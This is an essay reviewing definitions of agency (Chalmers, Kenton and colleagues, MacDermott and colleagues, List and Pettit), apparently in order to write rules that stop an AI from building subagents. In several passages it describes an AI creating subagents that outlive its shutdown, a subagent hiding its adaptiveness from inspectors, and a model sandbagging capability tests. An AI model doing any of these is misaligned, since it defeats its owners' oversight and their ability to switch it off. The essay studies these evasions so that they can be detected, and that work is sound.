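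Someone who only wants to predict what the man will do can ignore all this, because the readings all give the same prediction. It matters much more for subagents, because an observer who calls a company or a program an AI's subagent has to say what it is aiming at. In practice people rule out most of the strange readings by assuming that mistakes are small and random, as Orseau and colleagues do by allowing for occasional slips. That assumption is already normative. It is sensible for a triangle on a grid, but less obviously so for a candidate subagent whose maker had reasons to disguise its purpose.

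### Rocks with water running through them

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong left open whether his pile of wet rocks was art or a computer. Philosophers have argued about a more extreme case, in which the rocks are a computer no matter what anyone does with them.

Hilary Putnam argued in the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Suppose the automaton runs through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let "A" stand for its states at nine and eleven o'clock, and "B" for its states at ten and noon. The rock has then gone through A, B, A, B. With suitable labels, the same rock has run through any other sequence of states, including those of a program that plans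 how to take over a power station.

John Searle reached a similar conclusion in the early 1990s. He suggested that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an old word processor, because a large enough wall is bound to contain some pattern of moving molecules with the same structure as the program. For Searle, this meant that observers assign computation to an object rather than discovering it there as a physical property.

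If every rock or wall counted as running every program, a rule against building computers that pursue an AI's goals would forbid either everything or nothing. David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that labelling a rock's states as steps of a program matches only what the rock happened to do, while a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. If a word processor had received the letter Q instead of P, it would have had to show a Q, but nothing in a wall labelled as running that word processor would have changed to match.

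Chalmers saw that this condition was too weak on its own. A rock with a clock and a dial attached would satisfy it for simple automata that take no input, because the readings provide a new physical state for every possible state of the automaton at every moment. He therefore also required the object's structure to match the program's part by part, which almost nothing does by accident. A program's state consists of many pieces, such as the contents of each memory cell. The object must have a separate physical part for each piece, and these parts must affect one another as the program specifies.

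The reply works well for rocks that fell down a mountain, but less well for rocks that a person or an AI arranged on purpose. For example, a stone balanced where two channels of water meet, so that it tips only if both are flowing, is a logic gate. Enough of these gates make a computer in Chalmers's sense, and the pile may also be art.

The pile computes, but it may not be an agent, since it could be working out a table of tides. To tell, an inspector would need to know which program the pile was running. Chalmers's condition requires only that a suitable match exist between physical parts and program parts, and finding that match could be very hard if the builder had used an unusual code. Watching the pile might not help either, because a slow enough computer provides almost no evidence to an observer. The formula from Orseau and colleagues keeps the probability that the pile is an agent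 at its starting value of one half until the pile produces its first output.

A different arrangement of rocks is troublesome even though it computes almost nothing. Suppose an AI works out which sluices must open, and when, to flood a valley, then stacks the rocks so that the rising water opens the sluices in that order. The AI did all the planning. The pile would have done nothing sensible in different weather, so it lacks the structure that a planning program requires. But if the weather is as the AI expected, the valley floods just as surely as if a program were controlling the sluices. The adaptation test, which counts a system as an agent only if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects, would distinguish this pile from one that runs a planning program.

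### Beliefs that change as they should

Chalmers ruled out arbitrary labels by requiring them to match how an object works. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) applies a comparable requirement to beliefs. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) compares the question of when a system can be interpreted as having beliefs to the question of when a physical system computes.

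An observer who interprets a machine as having beliefs needs an interpretation map, which assigns to each of the machine's internal states a set of probabilities about something the machine cannot observe. The map is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one that Bayes' rule produces from the old belief and the input.

One of their machines stores a single number, how many more heads than tails it has received. An observer can interpret the machine as working out which of two biased coins produces the tosses. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that the first coin lands heads two thirds of the time, the second lands heads one third of the time, and both were equally likely at first. A stored difference of 2 then stands for odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the first coin. One more head raises the difference to 3, which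 stands for odds of 8 to 1. Bayes' rule requires this doubling because the first coin is twice as likely as the second to land heads.

The tosses need not come from a coin, because Virgo and colleagues look only at the machine's internal workings. Its beliefs can therefore be consistent but wrong. They also show that one machine may have several consistent readings, and that its workings don't determine which one to choose. For a machine with a finite number of states, any non-trivial reading requires some moves between states to be impossible. This is a demanding condition for physical objects, because if a stray jolt could send such a machine from any state to any other, however rarely, it would have only trivial readings.

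A machine that only counts tosses is not an agent, because it has no actions or goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add both. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which an agent has to collect as much reward as it can while seeing only part of its environment. A machine has a consistent interpretation as solving such a problem if its states stand for beliefs that obey Bayes' rule and if, in every state, it takes the best action given those beliefs.

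They build a machine of this kind from a known solution to a small textbook problem. Its whole state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that the hidden condition has the first of two values. The machine gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is higher. It never receives the rewards, which exist only in the observer's interpretation of the machine.

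Biehl and Virgo contrast this with Dennett's approach, which recommends the intentional stance when it predicts better. They ask only whether the reading contradicts the machine's workings. That question has a definite answer, but not one that is very useful for finding subagents. The observer must already know the machine's workings, which they admit is a strong assumption. The definition is also too strict about beliefs, because it requires exact Bayesian updating and so excludes a program that estimates probabilities quickly and quite well. It is too lenient about goals, because a constant reward makes every action the best one. Since every machine also has a reading in which there is nothing to have beliefs about, every machine meets the definition unless somebody adds a rule against trivial readings.

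McGregor and colleagues ignore a system's internal workings and consider only how it would behave in every situation. They treat its goal as succeeding at least once, and find that the beliefs an observer ascribes to it have to change in a slightly odd way. Suppose that after one step the system has a 0.9 probability of having already succeeded, but cannot tell whether it has. If it has succeeded, action A would bring a second, worthless success. If it has not, only action B will work.

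The system should choose B, because A helps only when there is nothing left to gain. But an observer who inferred its beliefs from its actions alone might conclude that it was sure it had failed. The beliefs an observer attributes to a system depend on the goals they attribute to it, and vice versa.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. In the approaches discussed so far, a reading either fits a system or doesn't, or has some probability of being the better one. The paper's example is a mouse that smells cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right.

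They first build a model of how a mouse that wants cheese might behave at each level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. At each level, the model is as random as it can be while still getting that much cheese on average. They then pick the level that best predicts the real mouse and compare it with pure guessing:

score = average of [ln(probability the model gives to the mouse's move) − ln(1/2)]

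The 1/2 is there because the mouse has two moves. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. One that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

This handles the constant utility function. If we assume that a mouse doesn't care what happens, the most random model of it is pure guessing, so the score is 0 whatever the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that rescaling a utility function doesn't change the score, and that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. So even if we suppose that a stone wants the sun to set, it scores 0 for that goal.

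The score is odd as a test for agents in two ways. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the cheese predicts its moves equally well. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and offer a version with a minus sign for such cases. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions. A thermostat that chooses between on and off a thousand times, with only one right choice each time, and always chooses correctly would score 693, a thousand times the mouse's score. Any cut-off for being an agent would have to allow for this.

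When nobody knows the goal, MacDermott and colleagues have the observer search a set of possible utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. If the set is unlimited, it will again include goals tailored to fit that behaviour. For a restriction on subagents, though, the relevant goal is often known. If an AI's task were to keep weather records online and its owners found a program on a rented computer, they could measure how well that goal predicted the program's behaviour. A high score would be good evidence that the program served the AI's task, though an archivist's own backup program might score just as well.

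A low score might only mean that the program was bad at its job. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with those abilities − random result)

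A model has a GD of 0.5 if it builds a tower 16 cm high when a random builder averages 15 cm and the model could reach 17 cm by making full use of its skills (these numbers are again only for illustration). A model with poor skills still scores 1 if it makes full use of them.

To find out what a model could do, the researchers split each task into subtasks and tested those separately. In one task, models had to measure the available blocks and then build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The measurements were noisy, but models could repeat them without limit. The researchers first recorded how accurately each model estimated the height of a single block when that was its only task. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

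Another task was to divide blocks into two towers as close to equal as possible. In a harder version, models also had to build the towers while 20% of their actions went wrong at random and 20% of the replies contained distracting text from Wikipedia. A final task combined measuring, planning and building.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities, even on these simple tasks. They often stopped measuring too early, although most could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was their only task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a goal-directedness of 1, and on the tasks that involved measuring, their shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance. Urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat. Each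 model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a real property of the model.

All eight models are now old, so their scores are poor evidence about current systems. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies. The method is still useful, but it assumes that models try their best on the subtasks. A model that deliberately did badly on them would seem less able than it was, and its GD would come out too high.

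The measure is also too narrow for a rule against subagents. Everitt and colleagues told each model its goal and measured how hard it worked towards it. A subagent that made only a moderate effort, with a GD of 0.5, would still be a subagent, and could do plenty of harm if it were capable enough.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same worry about confusing inability with a lack of purpose. The agent's behaviour held up well when its surroundings were changed in ways that left the task equally hard, but goal-like features irrelevant to the task did affect it. The researchers then used probes, which test for particular information in a model's internal activations, to check whether the agent represented facts relevant to its goal. Probes can help show whether a failing agent had a goal at all, but they require access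 to the agent's internals, which the intentional stance was supposed to make unnecessary.

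## Adapting to change as the mark of an agent

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong's best attempt at a definition, he suggested that subagents are reactive intelligences that can plan, so an inspector could recognise them by how little they leave to chance. This definition relies on the difference between a program that controls the valley's sluices, which could wait out a dry week, and the pile of rocks that can only open them in a set order.

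Suppose a meteor is on course for Earth. Normally, the future would be very different if the meteor's path shifted just enough to miss. But a capable subagent with a project on Earth would see the meteor coming and push it aside, so the future would be much the same on either path. If a random natural event that should have a large effect on the future has very little, something is probably reacting to it.

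Armstrong himself raised two objections to using this as a definition. One is that an AI can program its subagents not to react in the way the definition describes. For example, a subagent might let the meteor fall and carry on from a bunker on another continent. It would lose some equipment but still pursue the AI's goal, and the meteor would have its usual large effect on everyone else.

The other objection is that, without a definition of "agent", the test cannot account for other agents that might interfere with it. Armstrong imagines an alien on the asteroid that will optimise the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. He says this could completely reverse the definition but doesn't work out how. It might go as follows. If there is no subagent on Earth, the alien takes over and steers everything towards its own goals. Random events then have little effect, so the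 test wrongly indicates a subagent. If there is a subagent of the kind that lets meteors fall, the alien does nothing, random events have their usual effects, and the test indicates no subagent. An AI that had to keep the test negative would therefore have a reason to build a subagent.

The same problem can arise without aliens. Suppose a national archive would take over the weather records if nobody else looked after them. The records would then survive most accidents whether or not the AI had built anything, and an inspector using the test would suspect a subagent either way. Armstrong conceded that his test detects influential decisions in general, and creating a subagent is only one kind.

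### A robot and a hundred doors

Early in 2016, Armstrong tried to measure how much information a thing processes. His example is Clippy, an AI that wants a paperclip. The paperclip is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door permanently seals the others. Clippy is about to go to sleep, and a few seconds later an announcement will give the paperclip's location. Before it sleeps, Clippy can program a simple robot with a sound recorder to open a door for it.

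A robot that picks a door at random gets the paperclip 1% of the time, while one that uses the announcement gets it 100% of the time. The second robot does better because it takes in information its maker did not have and acts on it, as agents do.

Armstrong then added a human guard who tries to keep the robot away from the doors. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without knowing where the guard is. One with a giant cannon has to locate the guard first. An unarmed robot has to bargain with, seduce or trick the guard, which takes far more processing. More guards, cleverer guards or other agents with their own goals would add further grades.

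To calibrate the scale, Armstrong suggested two reference points. At the bottom is a robot that carries out some prepared action, such as opening a random door. At the top is a robot that Clippy has moved into and fully controls. He gave no formula, but a natural one would be

score = (robot's success rate − success rate at the bottom) / (success rate at the top − success rate at the bottom)

Suppose a robot mishears the announcement half the time and, when it does, picks a door at random. It succeeds 50.5% of the time, so its score is (0.505 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or 0.5.

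Armstrong hoped that such a scale could help define "effective" subagents, but he concluded that it would probably fail without something more. One possible reason is that the robot with the bomb, the most dangerous of the three, needs the least information to get past the guard, so it ranks as the least like an agent on a scale of processing. A robot's place on the scale also depends on the task. If the only test were to hear a number and open that door, a robot that could talk its way past any guard would rank no higher than a voice-controlled lock.

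Even the robot that always finds the paperclip may follow a fixed rule of opening the door whose number it hears. Suppose somebody repaints the numbers after Clippy has programmed the robot with a map of the old ones. A robot with a fixed rule opens the wrong door. Another robot might learn about the repainting and adjust its rule. The adaptation test treats this ability to adjust as the mark of an agent.

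### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. It starts from Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent to act. A firm sets its price to maximise profit, and if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably set a different one. By contrast, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the rock as an agent. They think the method from Orseau and colleagues might count it as one, because that method considers only what a system actually does.

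Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It decides to go left or right (D), ends up on one of the outer squares (X), and gets a utility of 1 if it finds cheese there and 0 otherwise (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

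D, X and U are object-level variables, which describe what happens in one round. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes the rule that produces it. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, *p*. The mechanism of U is the usual location of the cheese, *q*. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy.

An experimenter can intervene on either kind. Picking the mouse up in the middle of one round and putting it on the left square changes X but not the ice, and the mouse cannot adapt because it has no warning. Sanding the floor for every round from now on changes the mechanism of X, and the mouse can learn this from experience. Kenton and colleagues would let it finish learning over many rounds before recording its policy.

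With the original numbers, the mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

so it should go right. Changing either mechanism can reverse this:

| Goes the way it chose (*p*) | Cheese on the right (*q*) | Chance if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
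| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In the last row, the cheese is usually on the left, but the ice usually sends the mouse the opposite way from the one it chooses, so the mouse should try to go right. A mouse that learns to do this is responding to what its actions achieve as well as to where the cheese is.

### Marking decisions and utilities

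Kenton and colleagues use an algorithm that tests for such responses, so that they can find agents without knowing in advance where they are. It takes two variables at a time and changes the first while holding all variables outside the pair fixed. If the second changes too, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. For the mouse, this produces one arrow to the policy from the slipperiness of the ice and another from the location of the cheese.

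The mouse presumably cares about cheese for its own sake and about its position only as a means to cheese. The algorithm distinguishes the two by breaking the connection between each one and what it leads to. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that knows this no longer has reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so there is no connection to break, and the mouse still responds to the location of the cheese.

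The algorithm also checks that the mouse responds to where the cheese is because its choice affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenters always carry the mouse to a random square, its choice has no such effect, and its policy should stop responding to the cheese's location.

An arrow that passes both checks is a terminal edge. A second algorithm marks a variable as a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if one leads out of its mechanism. It therefore marks D as a decision, U as a utility and X as a chance variable. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent.

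Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm always gives the right answer under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds to every change in the best possible way. Another is that an agent with two equally good policies always chooses between them in the same way. Real mice satisfy neither assumption. The algorithm can still find real decisions under weaker conditions, but it may also label other things as decisions.

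The system must also be able to find out about the change. A man who rings a closed courier office because nobody has told him about its new hours is still an agent, but on that day he behaves like the rock in the pipe. This raises Armstrong's first objection again, because a subagent that suspects an experiment can keep its policy unchanged and appear not to have noticed. A negative result is therefore good evidence only if the subagent has something to lose by not adapting, or doesn't know that anyone is watching.

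### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt to the change, Kenton and colleagues say that it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently. The system consisting of the thermostat and the process that created it does adapt, so that system is an agent.

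Kenton and colleagues say much the same about systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. The policy is usually frozen after training, so it won't change if its actions start to have different effects. But training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent, while the trained policy generally doesn't. They admit that having to consider how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them.

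Others also exclude the thermostat, for different reasons. *The Road to Wanting*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI risk, points out that if a thermostat's thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater will keep running. The device does not predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from results. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls it a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent, because it only compares the temperature with a set point and does not weigh what the situation calls for. The three sources could disagree about a chess program that searches through millions of moves but never learns.

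The frozen policy is more controversial. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that agency requires learning. A bird that learns to eat red pellets has an internal state that occurs when the pellets are in view, and it learns to peck in that state partly because the state and the pellets go together. A thermostat doesn't learn to switch on in the cold, because its makers built in the connection. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection has to come from learning rather than evolution or design. Butlin thinks there is more to say in Dretske's defence but grants Dennett's point for the sake of argument.

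Butlin considers Dretske's condition too weak, because AlexNet, a program that learned to label pictures, would qualify as an agent under it. AlexNet's labels have no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin contrasts AlexNet with a program that learned to play Atari video games. When a move leads to a high score, the learning method passes some of the credit back to the earlier moves that made it possible. The program can therefore learn to prefer a move that scores nothing now but leads to a higher score later over one that scores a little now. Butlin considers this program an agent because it chooses outputs for the sake of later results.

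The same trained game player can thus pass Butlin's test because of its training history and fail the adaptation test because it no longer changes. If someone reversed the joystick, a frozen copy would keep steering the wrong way. Conversely, a planning program that an AI wrote from scratch, without any learning, might pass the adaptation test but fail Dretske's condition, so a rule based on learning alone would exempt it.

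### How quickly a system adapts

Some of the same researchers later treated adaptation as a matter of degree. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who notices the cold can put on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. The researchers suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, how many kinds of environmental change it can adapt to, and how many different goals it can adapt to.

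They put language models at the highest of Dennett's levels, because a user can teach them things in a prompt. This makes the exemption for frozen policies narrower than it looked in 2022. A trained language model may have fixed weights (the numbers that training set), but if a user tells it that the heater now cools, it can change its advice about when to switch the heater on. Most of the subagents that programmers start today are language models, so they would pass a test that counted changes during a conversation.

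Whether that counts as a change of policy depends on how long a round lasts. If a round is one reply, the model's policy changes when the user tells it about the heater. If a round is a whole conversation, the model has a fixed rule for turning conversations into replies, and the news about the heater is part of the input. Abel and colleagues made the same point about adaptivity in general. The shorter round seems better for finding subagents, because a helper that can change course halfway through a job is harder to stop than one that can't.

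Whether a system has agency in a particular model is separate from what it is capable of doing. MacDermott and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who waters his lawn because it makes the grass green, and who would water it less if someone replaced the grass with a kind that needed less water. If his sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that contained only the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk around the garden. Similarly, an inspector whose model covered only the weather records could miss a program that was waiting to do something else.

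### A subagent that cannot adapt

Kenton and colleagues don't apply their test to subagents, so this argument goes beyond their paper. Suppose the AI that looks after weather records writes a short program that checks a list of addresses every hour and replaces any missing copies. If the storage companies changed their software so that copying a file destroyed the original, the program would keep copying and gradually destroy the collection. It is not an agent by the adaptation test. But the AI would have written a different program if it had known about the change, so the program and the AI together pass the test.

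Neither result is much use for a direct restriction. A rule that tests the program alone would permit the program, even though it continues the AI's task after the owners have switched off the AI. A rule that tests the program and the AI together would also cover anything else the AI makes for a purpose, including a spreadsheet and the pile of rocks that opens the sluices, because the AI was already an agent and would have made them differently if they had worked differently. The joint test therefore shows that an agent designed something, but not whether that thing is a subagent or a tool.

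The test is also hard to carry out once the AI is off. The inspector would have to go back to before the AI wrote the program, change how copying works, tell the AI about the change, and see what it wrote. This might be possible with a saved copy of the AI. Otherwise, the inspector has to guess what the AI would have written.

A rule against adaptive helpers would still limit the AI. A helper that cannot adapt does only what its maker planned for, and its maker will not foresee everything, so it will be bad at getting round new obstacles. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system in which a human can override an agent's decisions, and find that the agent's best policy generally depends on how the human does this. A helper with a fixed policy cannot adjust when the overrides change, so its owners may find it easier to stop.

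This gives less protection the more the maker can foresee. The part of AlphaGo that picks a move directly from the board position does not change after training, and it would play just as before if the rules changed so that the lower score won. On its own, it fails the adaptation test, but it would still beat most people who play Go under the ordinary rules. Similarly, an AI that could foresee nearly every obstacle to its project could build a helper with a long list of fixed responses and lose very little by leaving out the ability to adapt.

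A subagent that does adapt is still hard to distinguish from its parent agent when the two have the same goal, which is the case Armstrong worried about most. Kenton and colleagues consider a human and a robot that both pursue the same utility, which only the human observes directly. Their algorithm assigns every decision to one agent. They treat this as a mistake and hope that later work will separate agents that share a utility.

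The mistake might be useful for restricting subagents. If an inspector found that decisions made on a rented computer belonged to the same agent as the AI's decisions, they would have good reason to switch off both. But the algorithm would merge any agents that served the same utility variable, however they came to serve it. If the AI and an independent archivist both acted to keep the weather records online in a model, the algorithm would treat the archivist's decisions as the AI's.

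An obedient helper can be missed in the opposite way if its only goal is to follow instructions. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward from each action, and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. If researchers change how actions affect the environment but hold the critic's policy fixed, the actor's policy stays the same. In the model from Kenton and colleagues, the actor's only goal is to follow the critic's advice, so the actor and critic are two agents with different utilities. If the model leaves out the critic's advice, it has only one agent, which is trying to influence the environment. An inspector who tested only an AI's obedient helper, with the AI's instructions held fixed, might likewise conclude that the helper had no interest in the AI's project.

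### Separating mechanisms from objects

Ryan Carey, who has worked on similar causal models, raised a more basic objection in a comment on zac_kenton (2022), *Discovering Agents*, a forum post summarising the paper. He wrote that the test works well on a diagram whose variables are already divided into mechanisms and objects. But a physical system does not come divided this way, so somebody has to decide what counts as a policy, and which of its causes count as representing the effects of the system's actions.

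The second requirement arises because an action cannot retroactively affect the policy that produced it. Something that exists beforehand, such as a memory or a belief, has to stand in for the action's effects. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant decides to fight because it represents a desire to save its queen and, if so, how accurate its belief about the coming battle must be. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and concluded that the definition is more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them in practice.

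Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the method relies on dividing the variables, but replied that in a game with many rounds, the division follows naturally once the object-level variables are known. An appendix to the paper shows how, using a program that repeatedly chooses a lever and receives a reward. Each round has a new choice and a new reward, but the rules behind them carry over. The program's policy in the second round depends on what it chose and received in the first. If the modeller leaves out these first-round events, the diagram has a direct arrow from the rule for rewards to the program's policy. Merging each rule with its counterpart in the next round then gives a diagram like the one for the mouse.

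Everitt answered the question about the reflex by arguing that humans would have had different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world. A reflex therefore reflects a decision by evolution, just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He said the same of the ant. He also mentioned a half-developed idea of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and can adapt without being redesigned, retrained or re-evolved. Humans would qualify, but ants probably would not quite.

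The distinction is sensible, but anyone writing a rule against subagents still has the same two unattractive options. They can count only proper agents, which exempts the program with fixed instructions, or they can also count anything with inherited agency, which includes reflexes, thermostats and most things people have designed.

The appendix only partly answers Carey, because somebody still has to choose the object-level variables, and that choice affects what the algorithm finds. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct. In a model with all three, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If the blueprint is left out, making the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the correctness of the reading is left out, the thermometer becomes the utility. Each description is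 reasonable, but a rule that forbade an AI to create things that make decisions would have to specify which one to use.

Running the algorithm on anything complicated would also take a lot of computation. Kenton guessed in the comments that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, though he had not considered it in detail. The number of pairs to compare grows at about that rate, but the version in the paper may have to check each pair under every setting of all the other variables. With 20 variables that each take two values, there are 380 ordered pairs, and up to 262,144 settings of the other 18 variables for each pair. Kenton suggested using fewer variables when this takes too much computation. He expected that doing so would not change whether the algorithm finds any agent, though it might change how many it finds, and he had no results to support this.

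Everitt thinks the clarity the algorithm brings matters much more than whether anyone can run it. One of his earlier proposals supports this view. In 2021, he and several colleagues suggested rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. They concluded from a diagram that the system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, later noticed that this depends on where the model comes from. If engineers build it from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions, and therefore the system's policy. By the adaptation test, the system could then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

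*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that accounts like this one model agents from the outside, and that predicting behaviour is different from explaining what causes it. The objection is only partly fair, since changing the world and checking for a response goes well beyond prediction. But such an experiment doesn't show which part of a machine produces the response, and somebody who wants to switch off a subagent needs to know that. The abstract of the later journal version, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, is more careful than the original, describing the algorithm as discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

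Everitt's answer also requires a repeated game with learning between rounds. The mouse can try the ice a thousand times, and so can a program in a simulation. But if a subagent's only job is to open one sluice on one night, an inspector would have nothing to compare until after the valley had flooded.

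## Corporations and other groups as agents

An inspector could test whether a company adapts by comparing the thousands of decisions it makes each year. When a supplier raises its prices, the company finds another, and when customers stop answering the phone, it writes to them. But it is unclear whether the company itself adapts or only the people who work there do. The answer could determine whether an AI that is forbidden to create agents may register a company.

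In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can have intentions of its own because it has an internal decision structure. This consists of a chart showing the company's posts and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for which decisions count as the company's, based on how they were made and whether they fit its established policy. If the staff follow the chart and the rules, French held, their separate votes and signatures together count as something the company did for its own reasons.

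One of French's examples was Gulf Oil's decision to join a cartel of uranium producers. If one executive had voted in favour because he had taken a bribe, French would blame him for that, but it was Gulf Oil that joined the cartel, and its reasons might have had nothing to do with the bribe.

John Danley, who thought that only individuals could intend anything, objected that such structures do not reflect how companies actually make decisions. This is a serious problem for using French's account to find subagents. French was asking whom to blame, and official procedure is a reasonable place to start answering that question. But an AI could bypass a company's official procedures and text instructions to its staff. On French's account, the company would have decided nothing, even though its staff were carrying out a plan.

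### Three judges and two premises

A stronger argument for group agents starts from a problem that legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate it with a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it, and not otherwise. Three judges vote as follows:

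| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a valid contract? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the defendant's behaviour breach it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority views are inconsistent, because most judges accept each premise and most reject the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant loses if the court decides by voting on the premises and wins if it decides by voting on liability. The court could also reject one of the premises. To hold a consistent view on all three questions, it has to overrule the majority on at least one.

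When a court votes on the premises, its view on liability doesn't depend only on its members' views on liability. If judges 1 and 2 had each answered no to both premises, each judge's view on liability would have been the same as before, but the court would have found the defendant not liable.

A group can even act against the wishes of all its members. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is right only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition still has two votes out of three, so the company will give up the pay rise if it decides by voting on each condition separately.

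Groups that never vote on several questions at once can run into the same difficulty over time. In another of their examples, a political party decides in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. It must either accept what its earlier decisions imply or reverse one of them, whatever the majority now prefers.

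### What the impossibility theorem assumes

List and Pettit prove that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its denial. It assumes that each member's judgments are consistent, complete (for each proposition, the member accepts either it or its denial) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the propositions they already accept).

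The theorem shows that no procedure can always give the group judgments of the same quality if it must work for every possible combination of such members, give every member equal influence, and treat all propositions alike. Treating propositions alike means that the group's answer to each depends only on which members accept it, and that the same pattern of votes leads to the same answer whatever the proposition.

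The proof for three judges is short. The last two conditions imply that whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges do. In the table, two judges accept that the contract is valid, two that it was breached and two that the defendant is not liable. If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three claims and contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough, the court doesn't accept "not liable", so by completeness it must accept "liable". Liability requires a valid contract, so the court must also accept that the contract is valid, but only two judges accept that, which in this case is not enough.

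A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. Deciding by premises gives up the equal treatment of propositions, and letting a chief judge decide everything gives up equal influence. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, instead restricts which combinations of views the members can hold. If the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other, majority voting gives consistent results, because with an odd number of members the person in the middle is always in the majority. The three judges can't form such a line, because each of them is alone on one question and would have to stand at one of its two ends.

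Majority voting works best when List's condition holds, but the group's opinions are then just those of the person in the middle. The case for a group mind separate from its members is therefore weakest under that condition.

The theorem shows that a group can't always reach consistent views by deriving its view on each question from its members' views on that question alone. This does not prove that any group is an agent. A spreadsheet could count the votes on the premises and work out a consistent verdict, but few people would call it an agent. In their later book, *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit require a group agent to have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both.

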